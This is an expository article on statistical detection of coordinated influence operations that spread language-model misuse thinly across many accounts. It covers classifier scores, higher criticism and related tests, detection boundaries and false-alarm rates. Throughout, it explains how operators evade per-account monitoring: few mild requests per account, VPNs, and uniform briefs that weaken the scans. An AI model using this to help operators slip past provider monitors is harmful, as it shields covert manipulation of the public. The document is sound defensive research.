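# Detecting coordinated low-volume misuse of language models by combining weak evidence across user accounts

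## Why one account is not enough evidence

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Operators now use commercial language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write social media comments, fake news articles and profiles of invented people. The companies that provide these models forbid this use, search their traffic for it and ban the accounts they find. To avoid detection, an operator can spread the work over dozens or thousands of accounts, so that each sends only a few unremarkable requests a day.

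A *campaign* is a set of accounts that one actor runs for one purpose, and its members are *campaign accounts*. One way for a provider to look for a campaign is to measure how unusual each account is, then test whether the whole population has more mildly unusual accounts than chance would produce. This doesn't require any single account to look guilty. But it assumes that innocent accounts behave in a certain way, and its usefulness depends largely on whether real users do.

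### What a provider sees, and how it becomes a score

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company collects consumer users' names and contact details, payment information and transaction history, prompts and uploaded files, the internet address and time of each request, and the browser, operating system and device identifiers. OpenAI also has the model's answers, since its own machines produce them. The policy names preventing fraud and misuse as one of its purposes for using data. It does not cover content from business customers, including those whose software sends requests to the model through the API. A single business account may represent thousands of the customer's own users.

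Few of these details identify a single person. A virtual private network (VPN) hides where a request comes from, and a university or a mobile operator can put thousands of people behind one internet address. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses public chat logs that identify accounts only by internet address, so some of its "accounts" are several people.

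Providers search all this with classifiers, which are programs, often language models themselves, that read a piece of text and return a number. The standard monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reads one request together with the conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 1. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10, averages several ratings by the same model, and raises a flag once the average reaches a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor sets that threshold according to how many false positives human reviewers have time to check.

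Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues write in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that the usual way to rate an account is to combine the ratings of its individual requests into something like a violation rate. But a request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one number per request discards the information that would distinguish them. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, they instead have a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) credits this technique with exposing automated influence operations that look like violations only in aggregate. However, the technique mostly aggregates one account's history, which provides little evidence if it consists of only twenty short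 comments.

### Fifty accounts

In a hypothetical case, a provider has 100,000 active accounts in one week, and a single operator runs 50 of them. Each of the 50 asks a few times a day for a short, chatty comment complaining that data centres push up household electricity bills, written in the voice of someone like a nurse or a retired electrician. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which accounts probably in China used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and asked for batches of short comments, some in the voices of ordinary Americans. One such account does not prove misuse, because plenty of people want help complaining about a bill, including students, campaigners and social media managers.

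Suppose the classifier gives every account a score between 0 and 1, and that 5% of ordinary accounts and 30 of the 50 campaign accounts score above 0.3. A cut-off at 0.3 then flags those 30 and about 5,000 ordinary accounts, so a reviewer has to open about 168 accounts for each one that belongs to the operator. If the provider raises the cut-off to 0.9, a score that one ordinary account in 10,000 reaches, only ten accounts are flagged, and in most weeks none of them belongs to the operator because its requests are too mild.

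Khilar tested something similar by adding 50 accounts to real traffic, each sending as many queries as a typical user. Those accounts were collecting the model's answers to copy its abilities, which is a different abuse hidden in the same way. Tests that looked at one account at a time caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Actual operators keep the volume per account at least as low. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports one network that relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

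The 30 mildly suspicious accounts give the provider little reason to suspect any one of them, but their number may still be evidence of a campaign. An extra 30 would be too few to notice across the whole population, where the provider expects about 5,000 accounts above 0.3 in a week without any campaign and chance alone typically moves that figure by about 70 in either direction. They are easier to detect if the provider counts only among the 2,000 accounts that asked for social media comments about energy prices. If 5% of ordinary accounts there also pass 0.3, the expected count without a campaign is 100, and chance typically moves it by about 10. With the operator's 50 accounts in the group, the count comes to about 128, which chance would match or beat in roughly three weeks out of a thousand. The provider now has fair evidence that something is going on, but still cannot tell which 30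 of the 128 accounts are the operator's.

### The statistical vocabulary

The reasoning in that last step is a hypothesis test. The *null hypothesis* is the dull explanation that the test tries to discredit, here that the week contains no campaign. A *p-value* is, in the informal definition of Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the probability under a specified statistical model that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. (The ASA is the American Statistical Association.)

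An *account p-value* is the probability that an ordinary account would score at least as suspicious as this one. In the example, an account scoring exactly 0.3 has an account p-value of 0.05. The provider can estimate this probability from a *reference history*, which is past traffic it presumes to be free of campaigns. The population p-value is the corresponding probability for the week as a whole, such as the three in a thousand above, which came from a single threshold. A *threshold scan* instead counts the account p-values below each of many thresholds, compares each count's excess with the variation expected by chance, and keeps the largest excess relative to that variation. The best-known threshold scan is higher criticism.

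A test fires when the population p-value falls below a limit the provider chooses, such as 0.01. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of campaign-free weeks in which the test fires. The *nominal* rate is the one the limit implies, which is 1% for a limit of 0.01. The *realised* rate is the one that occurs on actual traffic, and a test is *calibrated* if the two are close. *Power* is the probability that the test fires when a campaign is present. A stricter limit lowers the false-alarm rate but makes the test miss more campaigns.

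Two accounts are *independent* if learning one's score gives no information about the other's. The figure of three in a thousand depends on independence, because it was calculated by treating 2,000 accounts as 2,000 separate draws, each with a 5% chance of passing 0.3. Scans such as higher criticism, in their standard form, also depend on it. The *independence null* is the assumption that, with no campaign, account p-values are uniform (5% below 0.05, 1% below 0.01 and so on) and independent of one another.

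Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a population p-value of 0.003 does not mean that a campaign is 99.7% certain. They also warn that a small p-value can cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. A very small population p-value may therefore reflect only that the provider's users are not independent, which the provider could have expected without the test.

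### Existence, membership and harm

A threshold scan tests only whether a campaign exists. Which accounts belong to it and whether it does any harm are separate questions.

It is harder to identify which accounts belong to a campaign than to detect that a campaign exists. In the example, a count of 128 accounts was enough to raise the alarm, but about 98 of them belonged to ordinary users. Banning all 128 would ban those users along with 30 campaign accounts, and would leave 20 more of the operator's accounts running because they never passed 0.3.

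A better test statistic will not settle whether coordinated activity is harmful. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) treats authenticity and harmfulness as independent dimensions of coordination, and adds that harmfulness depends partly on who is judging. Activists, for example, can coordinate their posts without misrepresenting who they are. Even on social networks, where researchers have worked on this for years, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in separating harmful coordination from harmless. There is no reason to expect better results with language model traffic. In a Kenyan case described by Anthropic, one actor used an identical template for covert political posts and for marketing retail brands, so a statistic that detected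 the template would have flagged both. An alarm should therefore lead to human investigation rather than an automatic ban.

### How often an alarm is right

Investigation costs time, so it matters what share of alarms are real. That share depends on how common campaigns are as well as on the quality of the test, and people tend to forget how common campaigns are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out in 2000 for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Write *b* for the share of weeks that contain a campaign and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

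share of alarms that are real = (*b* × power) / (*b* × power + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose one week in 50 contains a campaign and the test has a power of 0.9. Out of 1,000 weeks, 20 contain a campaign, and the test fires in 18 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also fires in about 10 of the 980 clean weeks, so about 65% of alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, it fires in about 74 clean weeks, and only about 20% of alarms are real.

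The one-in-50 figure and the power of 0.9 are assumptions. Khilar measured the 7.5% false-alarm rate by running higher criticism at a nominal 1% on real chat traffic from weeks without a campaign. A provider that trusted the nominal rate would expect about two in three alarms to be real, when only one in five would be.

More power would barely help, because even a test that never missed a campaign would have a 7.5% false-alarm rate, and only about 21% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found the same problem in detecting computer break-ins, where the false-alarm rate matters most because innocent events far outnumber guilty ones. If campaigns occur in only one week in 500, even a true 1% false-alarm rate leaves about 15% of alarms real. Nobody knows the right value of *b* for influence operations, since a provider cannot count the campaigns it misses, and laboratory tests do not supply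 it. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark built to study it, so they avoid measures that depend on its frequency and report how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

If a provider runs one test a week on the whole population, a false-alarm rate of 7.5% produces about four false alarms a year, which a large company could easily investigate. In the example, though, the signal appeared only after the provider had narrowed the search to one topic. A provider that tests 200 topics separately each week will get about two false alarms a week at a 1% rate and fifteen at 7.5%. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, mills and ships which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

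### Why innocent accounts move together

The realised rate is most likely so far above the nominal one because ordinary users are not independent. Khilar gives two causes. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Such similarity among unrelated or legitimately related accounts is called *benign coordination*. A *block* is a group of accounts whose p-values rise and fall together because they share a prompt, a device or a template.

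One block can make high counts much more common in weeks without a campaign. Suppose the 2,000 accounts that write about energy prices include a class of 30 students, and there is no campaign. Once in 20 weeks their teacher sets an exercise in persuasive writing, and all 30 accounts go above 0.3. In the other 19 weeks none do. Each student's account p-value is correct, because the account passes 0.3 in 5% of weeks, as an ordinary account should. But in the week of the exercise the count comes to about 128, the same as with the operator's 50 accounts. The class raises the share of campaign-free weeks with a count of 128 or more from about 0.3% to about 3%.

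Before running the test, the provider could drop repeated prompts, merge accounts that share a device, and ignore known templates. This would stop the class from causing trouble, but it would also remove the best evidence that a single actor is behind the operator's 50 accounts, which share one brief and perhaps a few machines and a template.

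## How a scan over thresholds combines account p-values

We assume for now that ordinary accounts are independent. The provider still has to choose a threshold for counting accounts. In the energy-price example, it counted accounts with scores above 0.3, which correspond to p-values below 0.05, but it had no particular reason to prefer that threshold. Counting only accounts with p-values below 0.001 may show a careless operator's campaign much more clearly, but a careful operator may have no accounts with p-values that low. A threshold scan avoids the choice by counting accounts at every threshold.

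### The higher criticism statistic

The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story from his 1976 class notes, in which a young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests and is pleased to find 11 results significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by taking the share of significant results, subtracting 5%, and dividing by the amount that this share typically varies by chance. He suggested reading a value of 2 or more as a sign that the collection contains some real effects. The psychologist's value is about −0.4. Tukey called this test "higher criticism", a name that already belonged to a school of Biblical scholarship, according to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially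 for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015).

Tukey used a single threshold. Donoho and Jin try every threshold up to some limit, usually 0.5, and keep the largest value. Write *n* for the number of accounts, *t* for a threshold, and *N*(*t*) for the number of accounts whose p-value is at or below *t*. The higher criticism statistic is then

HC = maximum over *t* of (*N*(*t*) − *nt*) / √(*nt*(1 − *t*)).

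Under the independence null, each account's p-value has probability *t* of being at or below *t*, so the expected count without a campaign is *nt*. The numerator is the observed count's excess over *nt*, and the denominator is the count's standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies by chance. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all thresholds on the same scale, so it makes sense to compare them and take the maximum.

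To find the largest fraction, the provider only needs to sort the accounts by p-value and evaluate the fraction once for each. Between one observed p-value and the next, the count stays the same while the expected count rises, so the fraction can only peak at an observed p-value.

### An example with 10,000 accounts

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, and the smallest account p-value among them is 0.00004. At four of the thresholds it finds the following.

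| Threshold *t* | Expected count | Observed count | Standard deviation | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 545 | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 140 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 18 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of these four thresholds, the scan selects *t* = 0.01, which has the largest standardised excess, 4.0. The surplus is slightly larger at 0.05, but 45 accounts is small relative to the 500 expected by chance. At 0.0001, the count is twice the expected number, but the surplus is only one account.

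A provider that looked only at its most suspicious account would have found nothing. The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to judge a single extreme p-value, multiplies it by the number of accounts, which gives 0.4 here. A population of 10,000 ordinary accounts would contain a p-value this small about a third of the time.

The 4.0 still has to be converted into a population p-value. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the chance of such an excess would be about 1 in 30,000, according to a normal table. But the scan took the best of many thresholds, so its p-value has to account for that choice.

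### Why the list below the threshold is not a ban list

As in the energy-price example, banning all 140 accounts with p-values below 0.01 would mostly affect ordinary users, because about 100 accounts would fall below that threshold by chance. The surplus of 40 probably overstates the number of campaign accounts, because the threshold was chosen for its high count, and high counts are usually partly due to chance.

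A stricter cut-off doesn't help much. Of the 18 accounts below 0.001, about 10 are probably ordinary. Of the two below 0.0001, one is.

This limitation is not specific to higher criticism. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) separates three tasks of increasing difficulty: detecting that there are any signals, picking out some of them reliably, and sorting nearly all cases correctly into signal and noise. Each task has its own minimum signal strength. If a campaign's signal strength falls between the first and second minimums, a good test can detect the campaign, but no method can reliably identify even some of its members from the p-values. The provider then needs other evidence, such as shared wording or payment details, before it can act against anyone.

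### Fisher, the minimum p-value and Berk-Jones

Higher criticism is one of several ways to combine many p-values into one. Which method has the most statistical power depends on how evidence of the campaign is spread across accounts.

**Fisher's method** adds up evidence from every account. An account with p-value *p* contributes −2 ln *p*, which averages 2 for ordinary accounts and grows as *p* shrinks. Without a campaign, the total for *n* accounts follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, so for 10,000 accounts it averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 200. If the 40 surplus accounts in the example have p-values of around 0.005, each contributes 10.6 instead of 2. Together they raise the total by about 340, or 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 for the scan. The signal is weaker because the total also includes the other 9,960 accounts, which contribute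 mostly noise.

Fisher's method does better than the scan when many accounts are each slightly unusual. A *z-score* expresses an account's p-value as a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.16 becomes 1, 0.023 becomes 2 and 0.0013 becomes 3. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts have z-scores that run 0.3 higher than those of ordinary accounts, Fisher's total rises by about 3 standard deviations. The best single threshold shows an expected excess of about 2.4 standard deviations, before any correction for searching over many thresholds. An influence operation would run far fewer than a tenth of all accounts, but it might run a tenth of those writing about one topic in one week.

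**The minimum p-value test** uses only the smallest account p-value and applies the Bonferroni correction. It suits a campaign in which one or two accounts show strong evidence of misuse. A single p-value of 0.000001 among 10,000 accounts becomes 0.01 after correction, regardless of the other p-values. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, also like the test's transparency, because each alarm can be traced to one particular result. Unlike higher criticism, the test keeps its false-alarm guarantee when accounts are dependent.

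A single extreme account can also produce a very large higher criticism score. With a p-value of 0.000001, the expected count at that threshold is 0.01 and the observed count is 1, so the standardised excess is 0.99 / 0.1, or about 9.9. Chance alone produces such an account in one campaign-free week in a hundred. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant, HC+, which ignores p-values below 1/*n* (here 0.0001). This removes most of the spuriously large scores but, as Li and Fithian point out, also makes the test nearly useless against a campaign with only one or two extreme accounts. Porter and Stewart (2020), in *Beyond HC*, call the choice between the two versions a dilemma, because the analyst doesn't know in advance where the evidence lies. They recommend using HC+ and considering a different test if its maximum occurs close to 1/*n*.

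**The Berk-Jones test**, from 1979, scans the same thresholds but measures the excess with a likelihood ratio. Let *F* = *N*(*t*)/*n* be the observed share of accounts at or below *t*. At each threshold where *F* exceeds *t*, the test compares the probability of the observed count if the true share is *F* with its probability if the true share is *t*. The logarithm of that ratio is

*n* × [*F* ln(*F*/*t*) + (1 − *F*) ln((1 − *F*)/(1 − *t*))],

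and the test keeps the largest value. Doubling it and taking the square root gives a figure comparable to a standardised excess. In the example the four thresholds give 2.0, 3.8, 2.3 and 0.9, so Berk-Jones would pick the same threshold as higher criticism. The two part ways when counts are tiny. The lone account with a p-value of 0.000001 gets about 2.7 from Berk-Jones instead of 9.9, because the likelihood ratio doesn't treat a count of one as if it followed a bell curve.

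Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, found in numerical comparisons that this difference matters in practice. Berk-Jones had more power over a broad range of sample sizes, and higher criticism lost much of its power to its bell-curve standardisation except when there were very few signals. The loss grew as the permitted false-alarm rate got smaller. In simulations, Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that Berk-Jones became the better test when the number of signals exceeded roughly the fourth root of the population. For 100,000 accounts that is about 18, so higher criticism would be the better choice against a campaign of 10 accounts and Berk-Jones against one of 50. Walther also proposed averaging the likelihood ratios over thresholds instead of taking the largest, which seemed to match the better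 of the two tests in each case.

### How weak a campaign can be and still be detectable

All these tests fail if the campaign is small or careful enough. To find where that happens, Donoho and Jin use what they later named the *rare-and-weak model*. Ordinary accounts' z-scores follow the standard bell curve. A small share ε of accounts belongs to the campaign, and their z-scores follow the same curve moved up by a fixed amount μ, the *shift*. All accounts are independent.

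The mathematics becomes tractable when the population grows without limit and the campaign gets rarer as it does. Donoho and Jin set ε = *n*^(−β) and μ = √(2*r* ln *n*). The exponent β measures the campaign's rarity, and the campaign has *n*^(1−β) accounts, which is √*n* accounts at β = 1/2 and a single account at β = 1. The number *r* measures the campaign's strength. At *r* = 1 the shift μ equals √(2 ln *n*), which is about where the most extreme of *n* ordinary accounts lies, so for *r* below 1 a typical campaign account doesn't stand out from the most extreme ordinary ones.

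For each β there is a critical value of *r*, and the curve that these values trace is the *detection boundary*:

- *r*\*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
- *r*\*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

The two formulas come from asking where the standardised excess is largest. Count the accounts with z-scores above √(2*q* ln *n*), where *q* lies between *r* and 1. Leaving out slowly changing factors, ordinary accounts contribute *n*^(1−*q*) to the count, so chance moves it by the square root of that. The campaign contributes *n*^(1−β−(√*q*−√*r*)²). Dividing the campaign's contribution by the chance variation gives *n* raised to the power

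(1 + *q*)/2 − β − (√*q* − √*r*)².

If this exponent is positive, the excess grows without limit as the population grows. If it is negative, the excess becomes too small to distinguish from the noise. The exponent is largest at *q* = 4*r*, which corresponds to a z-score of 2μ. Campaign accounts are most common near μ, so a threshold of 2μ excludes most of them, but it excludes an even larger share of ordinary accounts. At *q* = 4*r* the exponent equals *r* − (β − 1/2), and setting it to zero gives the first formula.

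When *r* is above 1/4, a z-score of 2μ lies beyond almost every ordinary account, so setting the threshold that high gains nothing. The best threshold is then at *q* = 1, the edge of the ordinary population. The exponent there is 1 − β − (1 − √*r*)², and setting it to zero gives the second formula. In this range the campaign is so rare that all the evidence is in the most extreme z-scores, which is why the minimum p-value test does as well as higher criticism. For larger campaigns, with β below 3/4, the minimum p-value test needs a bigger shift than higher criticism does.

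This argument shows that counting works above the boundary, but not that every test fails below it. For the second claim, Donoho and Jin rely on earlier work by Ingster on the likelihood ratio test, the best possible test when ε and μ are known exactly. As the population grows, the sum of that test's false-alarm probability and its probability of missing the campaign goes to 0 above the boundary and to 1 below it, which is no better than guessing. Donoho and Jin show that higher criticism also reaches full power everywhere above the boundary, without requiring the campaign's size or strength as inputs. Fisher's method fails throughout this range because fewer than √*n* campaign accounts with such shifts can't noticeably change a total that includes every account.

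The scan is optimal only if it covers a wide enough range of thresholds. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) describes the boundary of the full scan as the lower envelope of the boundaries for single thresholds, so in the limit the scan does as well as the best threshold for each campaign. Leaving out the larger thresholds loses only a little power, and only for the larger campaigns in the range, but leaving out the smallest ones can make small campaigns undetectable. If a provider with 100,000 accounts uses no threshold below 0.01, it expects 1,000 accounts to fall below that threshold by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. A campaign of 10 accounts can add at most 10 to that count, however blatant the misuse is.

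### What the boundary means for 100,000 accounts

In the earlier example, 50 of 100,000 accounts belong to the campaign, the same numbers Khilar uses to illustrate production scale. The share is 0.0005, which makes β about 0.66. The first formula then gives *r*\* = 0.16, which corresponds to a shift of √(2 × 0.16 × ln 100,000), or about 1.9 standard deviations. A campaign of 10 accounts has β = 0.8, so the second formula applies and gives a shift of about 2.7. The table also covers a campaign of 200 accounts and lists the corresponding limits for the minimum p-value test.

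| Campaign accounts | Smallest detectable shift, higher criticism | Smallest detectable shift, minimum p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A typical campaign account has a p-value of about 0.03 at a shift of 1.9 and about 0.004 at a shift of 2.7. So a test on account p-values can find a small campaign only if each of its accounts is fairly unusual. The scan gains little over the minimum p-value for campaigns of 50 accounts, and its advantage becomes substantial only for campaigns of a few hundred.

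These figures are limits as the population grows indefinitely, and they are too optimistic for a real one. With 50 campaign accounts at a shift of 1.9, the best threshold is around 0.001. About 100 of the 100,000 accounts would fall below it by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, and the campaign adds about 6. That excess is 0.6 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. For the expected excess to reach 4 standard deviations, as in the 10,000-account example, the shift has to be about 2.9, even if the provider counts at thresholds as low as 1 in 100,000. The boundary marks where detection becomes possible in principle, so a provider should treat it as a minimum.

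The gap arises because the excess grows very slowly near the boundary, as a small power of *n*. Donoho and Jin worked out a case with √*n* campaign accounts and *r* = 0.05, where the boundary is at *r* = 0. With a million accounts, the excess at the most informative threshold is about 1.6, while the maximum over a campaign-free population is roughly 2.3. With ten billion accounts, more than there are people, the two figures are 2.3 and 2.5. Further from the boundary, the test works well at realistic sizes. In their simulations with a million observations, 1,000 of them shifted by about 2, the values of higher criticism with and without the signal were well separated.

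Narrowing the population can help more than improving the test. Suppose the provider can limit its search to the 2,000 accounts that wrote about energy prices. The 50 campaign accounts are then no longer rare in the model's sense, because 50 is more than √2,000, or about 45. At a threshold of 0.001, about 2 accounts fall below the threshold by chance, and the campaign still adds about 6. The same shift of 1.9 therefore produces an expected excess of about 4 standard deviations instead of 0.6. However, the provider has to know which topic to search, or else search many.

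### Campaigns that don't fit the model

The model gives every campaign account the same underlying shift, but real operators' accounts probably differ, since some will handle blunter requests than others. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the detection boundary for a much wider class of mixtures, including those with non-normal scores and unequal signals. Under mild conditions, higher criticism remains optimal in the limit across this class. When the shifts vary up to some maximum, that maximum determines the boundary, so an operator gains little from making most of its accounts milder if a fixed share stays blatant.

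Cai and Wu also restate an earlier result on campaigns whose scores have a different variance from those of ordinary accounts. When the campaign's variance σ² is below 2 and the campaign isn't too rare, the first formula becomes (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2). If a shared brief makes the 50 accounts more alike, so that their z-scores have half the ordinary variance, the smallest detectable shift rises from 1.9 to about 2.4. A more uniform campaign is therefore harder to detect, which is rather perverse for a test of coordination. This happens because the scan measures how extreme the accounts are but not how similar they are to each other, and a more uniform campaign has fewer accounts in the far tail.

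Whether the shifts vary across accounts also affects which test is best. Li and Fithian show that if the shifts follow a distribution with tails at least as heavy as a bell curve's, then under mild conditions the minimum p-value test is optimal for every campaign smaller than √*n*, and higher criticism loses its theoretical advantage. They simulated 50,000 tests with shifts drawn from such a distribution. For these small campaigns, the minimum p-value, higher criticism and Berk-Jones tests had very similar power, while HC+ had very little. For much larger campaigns, a chi-squared test, which sums squared z-scores much as Fisher's method sums logarithms, had more power than any of them. Li and Fithian suggest running the chi-squared and minimum p-value tests together, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate. In their simulations, this combination did at least as well as higher criticism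 at every campaign size.

That is a serious argument against using a scan, but it assumes that some of the campaign's accounts are careless. An operator who keeps every request mild, like the one in the energy-price example, limits how suspicious its accounts can look. Porter and Stewart analyse a similar case, in which campaign accounts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and some upper limit. For 50 campaign accounts among 100,000, their large-*n* formulas imply that higher criticism can detect the campaign if the upper limit is below about 0.025. The minimum p-value test needs a limit below about 0.0005, which is fifty times smaller. In this model, the scan is worth using at every campaign size below √*n*, and the case for it depends on operators being careful and consistent.

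Porter and Stewart also show that another test can outperform higher criticism in its original setting, the bell-curve model. The test they recommend gives each account a weight that rises exponentially with its z-score, adds up the weights, and tries many rates of increase instead of many thresholds. Close to the boundary, it has slightly more power than higher criticism, a difference too small to show up in Donoho and Jin's analysis. This advantage at least partly reverses in the model with an upper limit on p-values. Porter and Stewart explain that each of these tests is tailored to some simple model of the signal, including higher criticism, which its inventors had presented as not tied to any such model.

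The model also assumes that all accounts are equally informative, but an account with 500 requests gives the classifier far more evidence than one with five. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, proves that plain higher criticism is no longer optimal when units differ in this way. The remedy is to compute the statistic only on units with at least a certain amount of data, repeat this for several minimum amounts, and keep the largest result. In simulations with 100,000 units, the improvement was greater when the amounts of data varied more. However, Chan's result assumes that signals are as common among units with plenty of data as among the rest. An operator who spreads a campaign thinly over many accounts tries to keep the signals in accounts with little data, so a provider that excludes those accounts may miss the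 whole campaign.

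## Computing the false-alarm rate when accounts are independent

In the example with 10,000 accounts, the largest standardised excess was 4.02 before rounding. To convert this to a population p-value, the provider needs to know how often a scan of 10,000 ordinary accounts would reach 4.02 at one or more thresholds. This happens far more often than the 1 in 30,000 rate for a single threshold.

The scan tries thousands of thresholds, but it has far fewer separate chances of a false alarm because the counts at nearby thresholds are strongly correlated. For example, nearly all the accounts below 0.011 are also below 0.010. The correlation between the standardised counts at two small thresholds is roughly the square root of the ratio of the smaller to the larger, so each doubling of the threshold provides a partly new test. The threshold doubles about 12 times between 1/10,000 and 1/2, and the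 effective number of tests grows like ln *n*. The largest of *K* independent normal draws is typically about √(2 ln *K*), so the largest excess in a campaign-free population grows very slowly, like √(2 ln ln *n*).

### Jaeschke's formula

Jaeschke worked out the full limiting distribution in 1979. In the version that *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* gives for thresholds between 1/*n* and 1/2, the probability that ordinary accounts produce a value above *h* is approximately

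1 − exp(−e^(−*x*) / (2√π)), where *x* = *h*√(2 ln ln *n*) − 2 ln ln *n* − ½ ln ln ln *n*.

For 10,000 accounts, ln ln *n* is 2.22 and ln ln ln *n* is 0.80. With *h* = 4.02, this makes *x* = 8.47 − 4.44 − 0.40 = 3.63, and the p-value is about 0.7%. The constant in the formula is worth checking because published versions differ. In 2004, Donoho and Jin gave a limit with twice this tail probability, which suits a scan over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and would give 1.5% here. Their 2015 review gives the constant for a scan over half that range.

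For a scan with no lower limit on *t*, 0.7% is far too low, because the smallest account p-value alone causes false alarms more often than that. Let *p* be that p-value and let *E* = *np* be the number of accounts expected at or below it. The observed count there is 1, so the standardised excess is very nearly (1 − *E*)/√*E*. This exceeds 4.02 when √*E* is below (√(4.02² + 4) − 4.02)/2 = 0.235, which requires *E* below 0.055 and *p* below 0.0000055. Among 10,000 independent uniform p-values, the chance of at least one that small is 1 − e^(−0.055), or about 5.4%. A single ordinary account therefore pushes the unrestricted scan past 4.02 in about one clean week in 19, seven times as often as the formula gives for the whole scan.

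A larger population doesn't help at any size that could exist. The distribution of *E* barely depends on *n*, so the 5.4% hardly changes. The formula's p-value for 4.02 rises with *n*, but it reaches 5.4% only when *n* is around 10^89. Simulations that Donoho and Jin ran in 2015 show the same thing for the threshold that gives a scan a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Accounts | Formula | Simulated, scan from 1/*n* | Simulated, unrestricted scan |
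|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.83 | 3.95 | 10.08 |
| 5,000 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 9.88 |
| 25,000 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 10.20 |
| 125,000 | 3.93 | 3.99 | 9.92 |

For the scan that starts at 1/*n*, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7% at *h* = 4.02, close to the correct figure of about 0.9%, though partly by luck. Li and Siegmund trace the formula's weakness to a step that treats the counts as normal. Counts of a few accounts follow a Poisson distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. The normal calculation behind the formula is ½ ln *n* × *h* × φ(*h*), where φ is the standard normal density, and it gives only 0.2%. Simplifications made in taking the limit then raise this to 0.7%.

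### Better ways to get the p-value

The simplest remedy is the HC+ variant, which starts the scan at *t* = 1/*n*. Accounts with smaller p-values still count at every higher threshold. The value needed for a 1% false-alarm rate drops from about 10 to about 4, so the example's 4.02 just passes.

The difference widens as the provider allows fewer false alarms. A provider that tests 200 topics every week runs 10,400 tests a year, so limiting false alarms to one a year requires a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per test. The unrestricted scan exceeds a large value *h* in roughly 1/*h*² of clean weeks, so its threshold would have to be about 100, which no plausible campaign of mildly suspicious accounts would reach.

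*Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) uses a different repair, dividing each excess by a standard deviation based on the observed share of accounts, *F*, instead of the threshold *t*. The *k* smallest p-values then can't produce a value much above √*k*, so the smallest one contributes at most about 1.

Li and Siegmund improve the false-alarm calculation for the same statistic. The scan exceeds *h* exactly when, for some *k*, the *k*-th smallest p-value falls below a bound that depends on *k*, *n* and *h*. They divide this event into non-overlapping cases by the largest such *k*, then approximate the probability of each case. For a threshold of 4.02, these probabilities add up to a false-alarm rate of about 8% for the unrestricted scan. Their approximation was close to simulation in all 24 comparisons, which covered 400 to 30,000 tests and four statistics, and was usually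 slightly high.

The false-alarm rate can also be computed exactly. *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) builds on methods that move through the same bounds one at a time. At each bound, these methods keep the probability of each possible count of accounts with no bound crossed so far. The total probability left at the last bound is the probability that the scan stays below *h*. Moscovich's algorithm is faster because it jumps over many bounds at once and then subtracts the cases that crossed one on the way. It takes 0.15 seconds for 10,000 accounts and can handle hundreds of thousands. An older recursive formula combined huge binomial coefficients with tiny probabilities and became numerically unstable beyond about 120 accounts. To find the critical value for a chosen false-alarm rate, the provider repeats the calculation, halving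 the range of candidate values each time.

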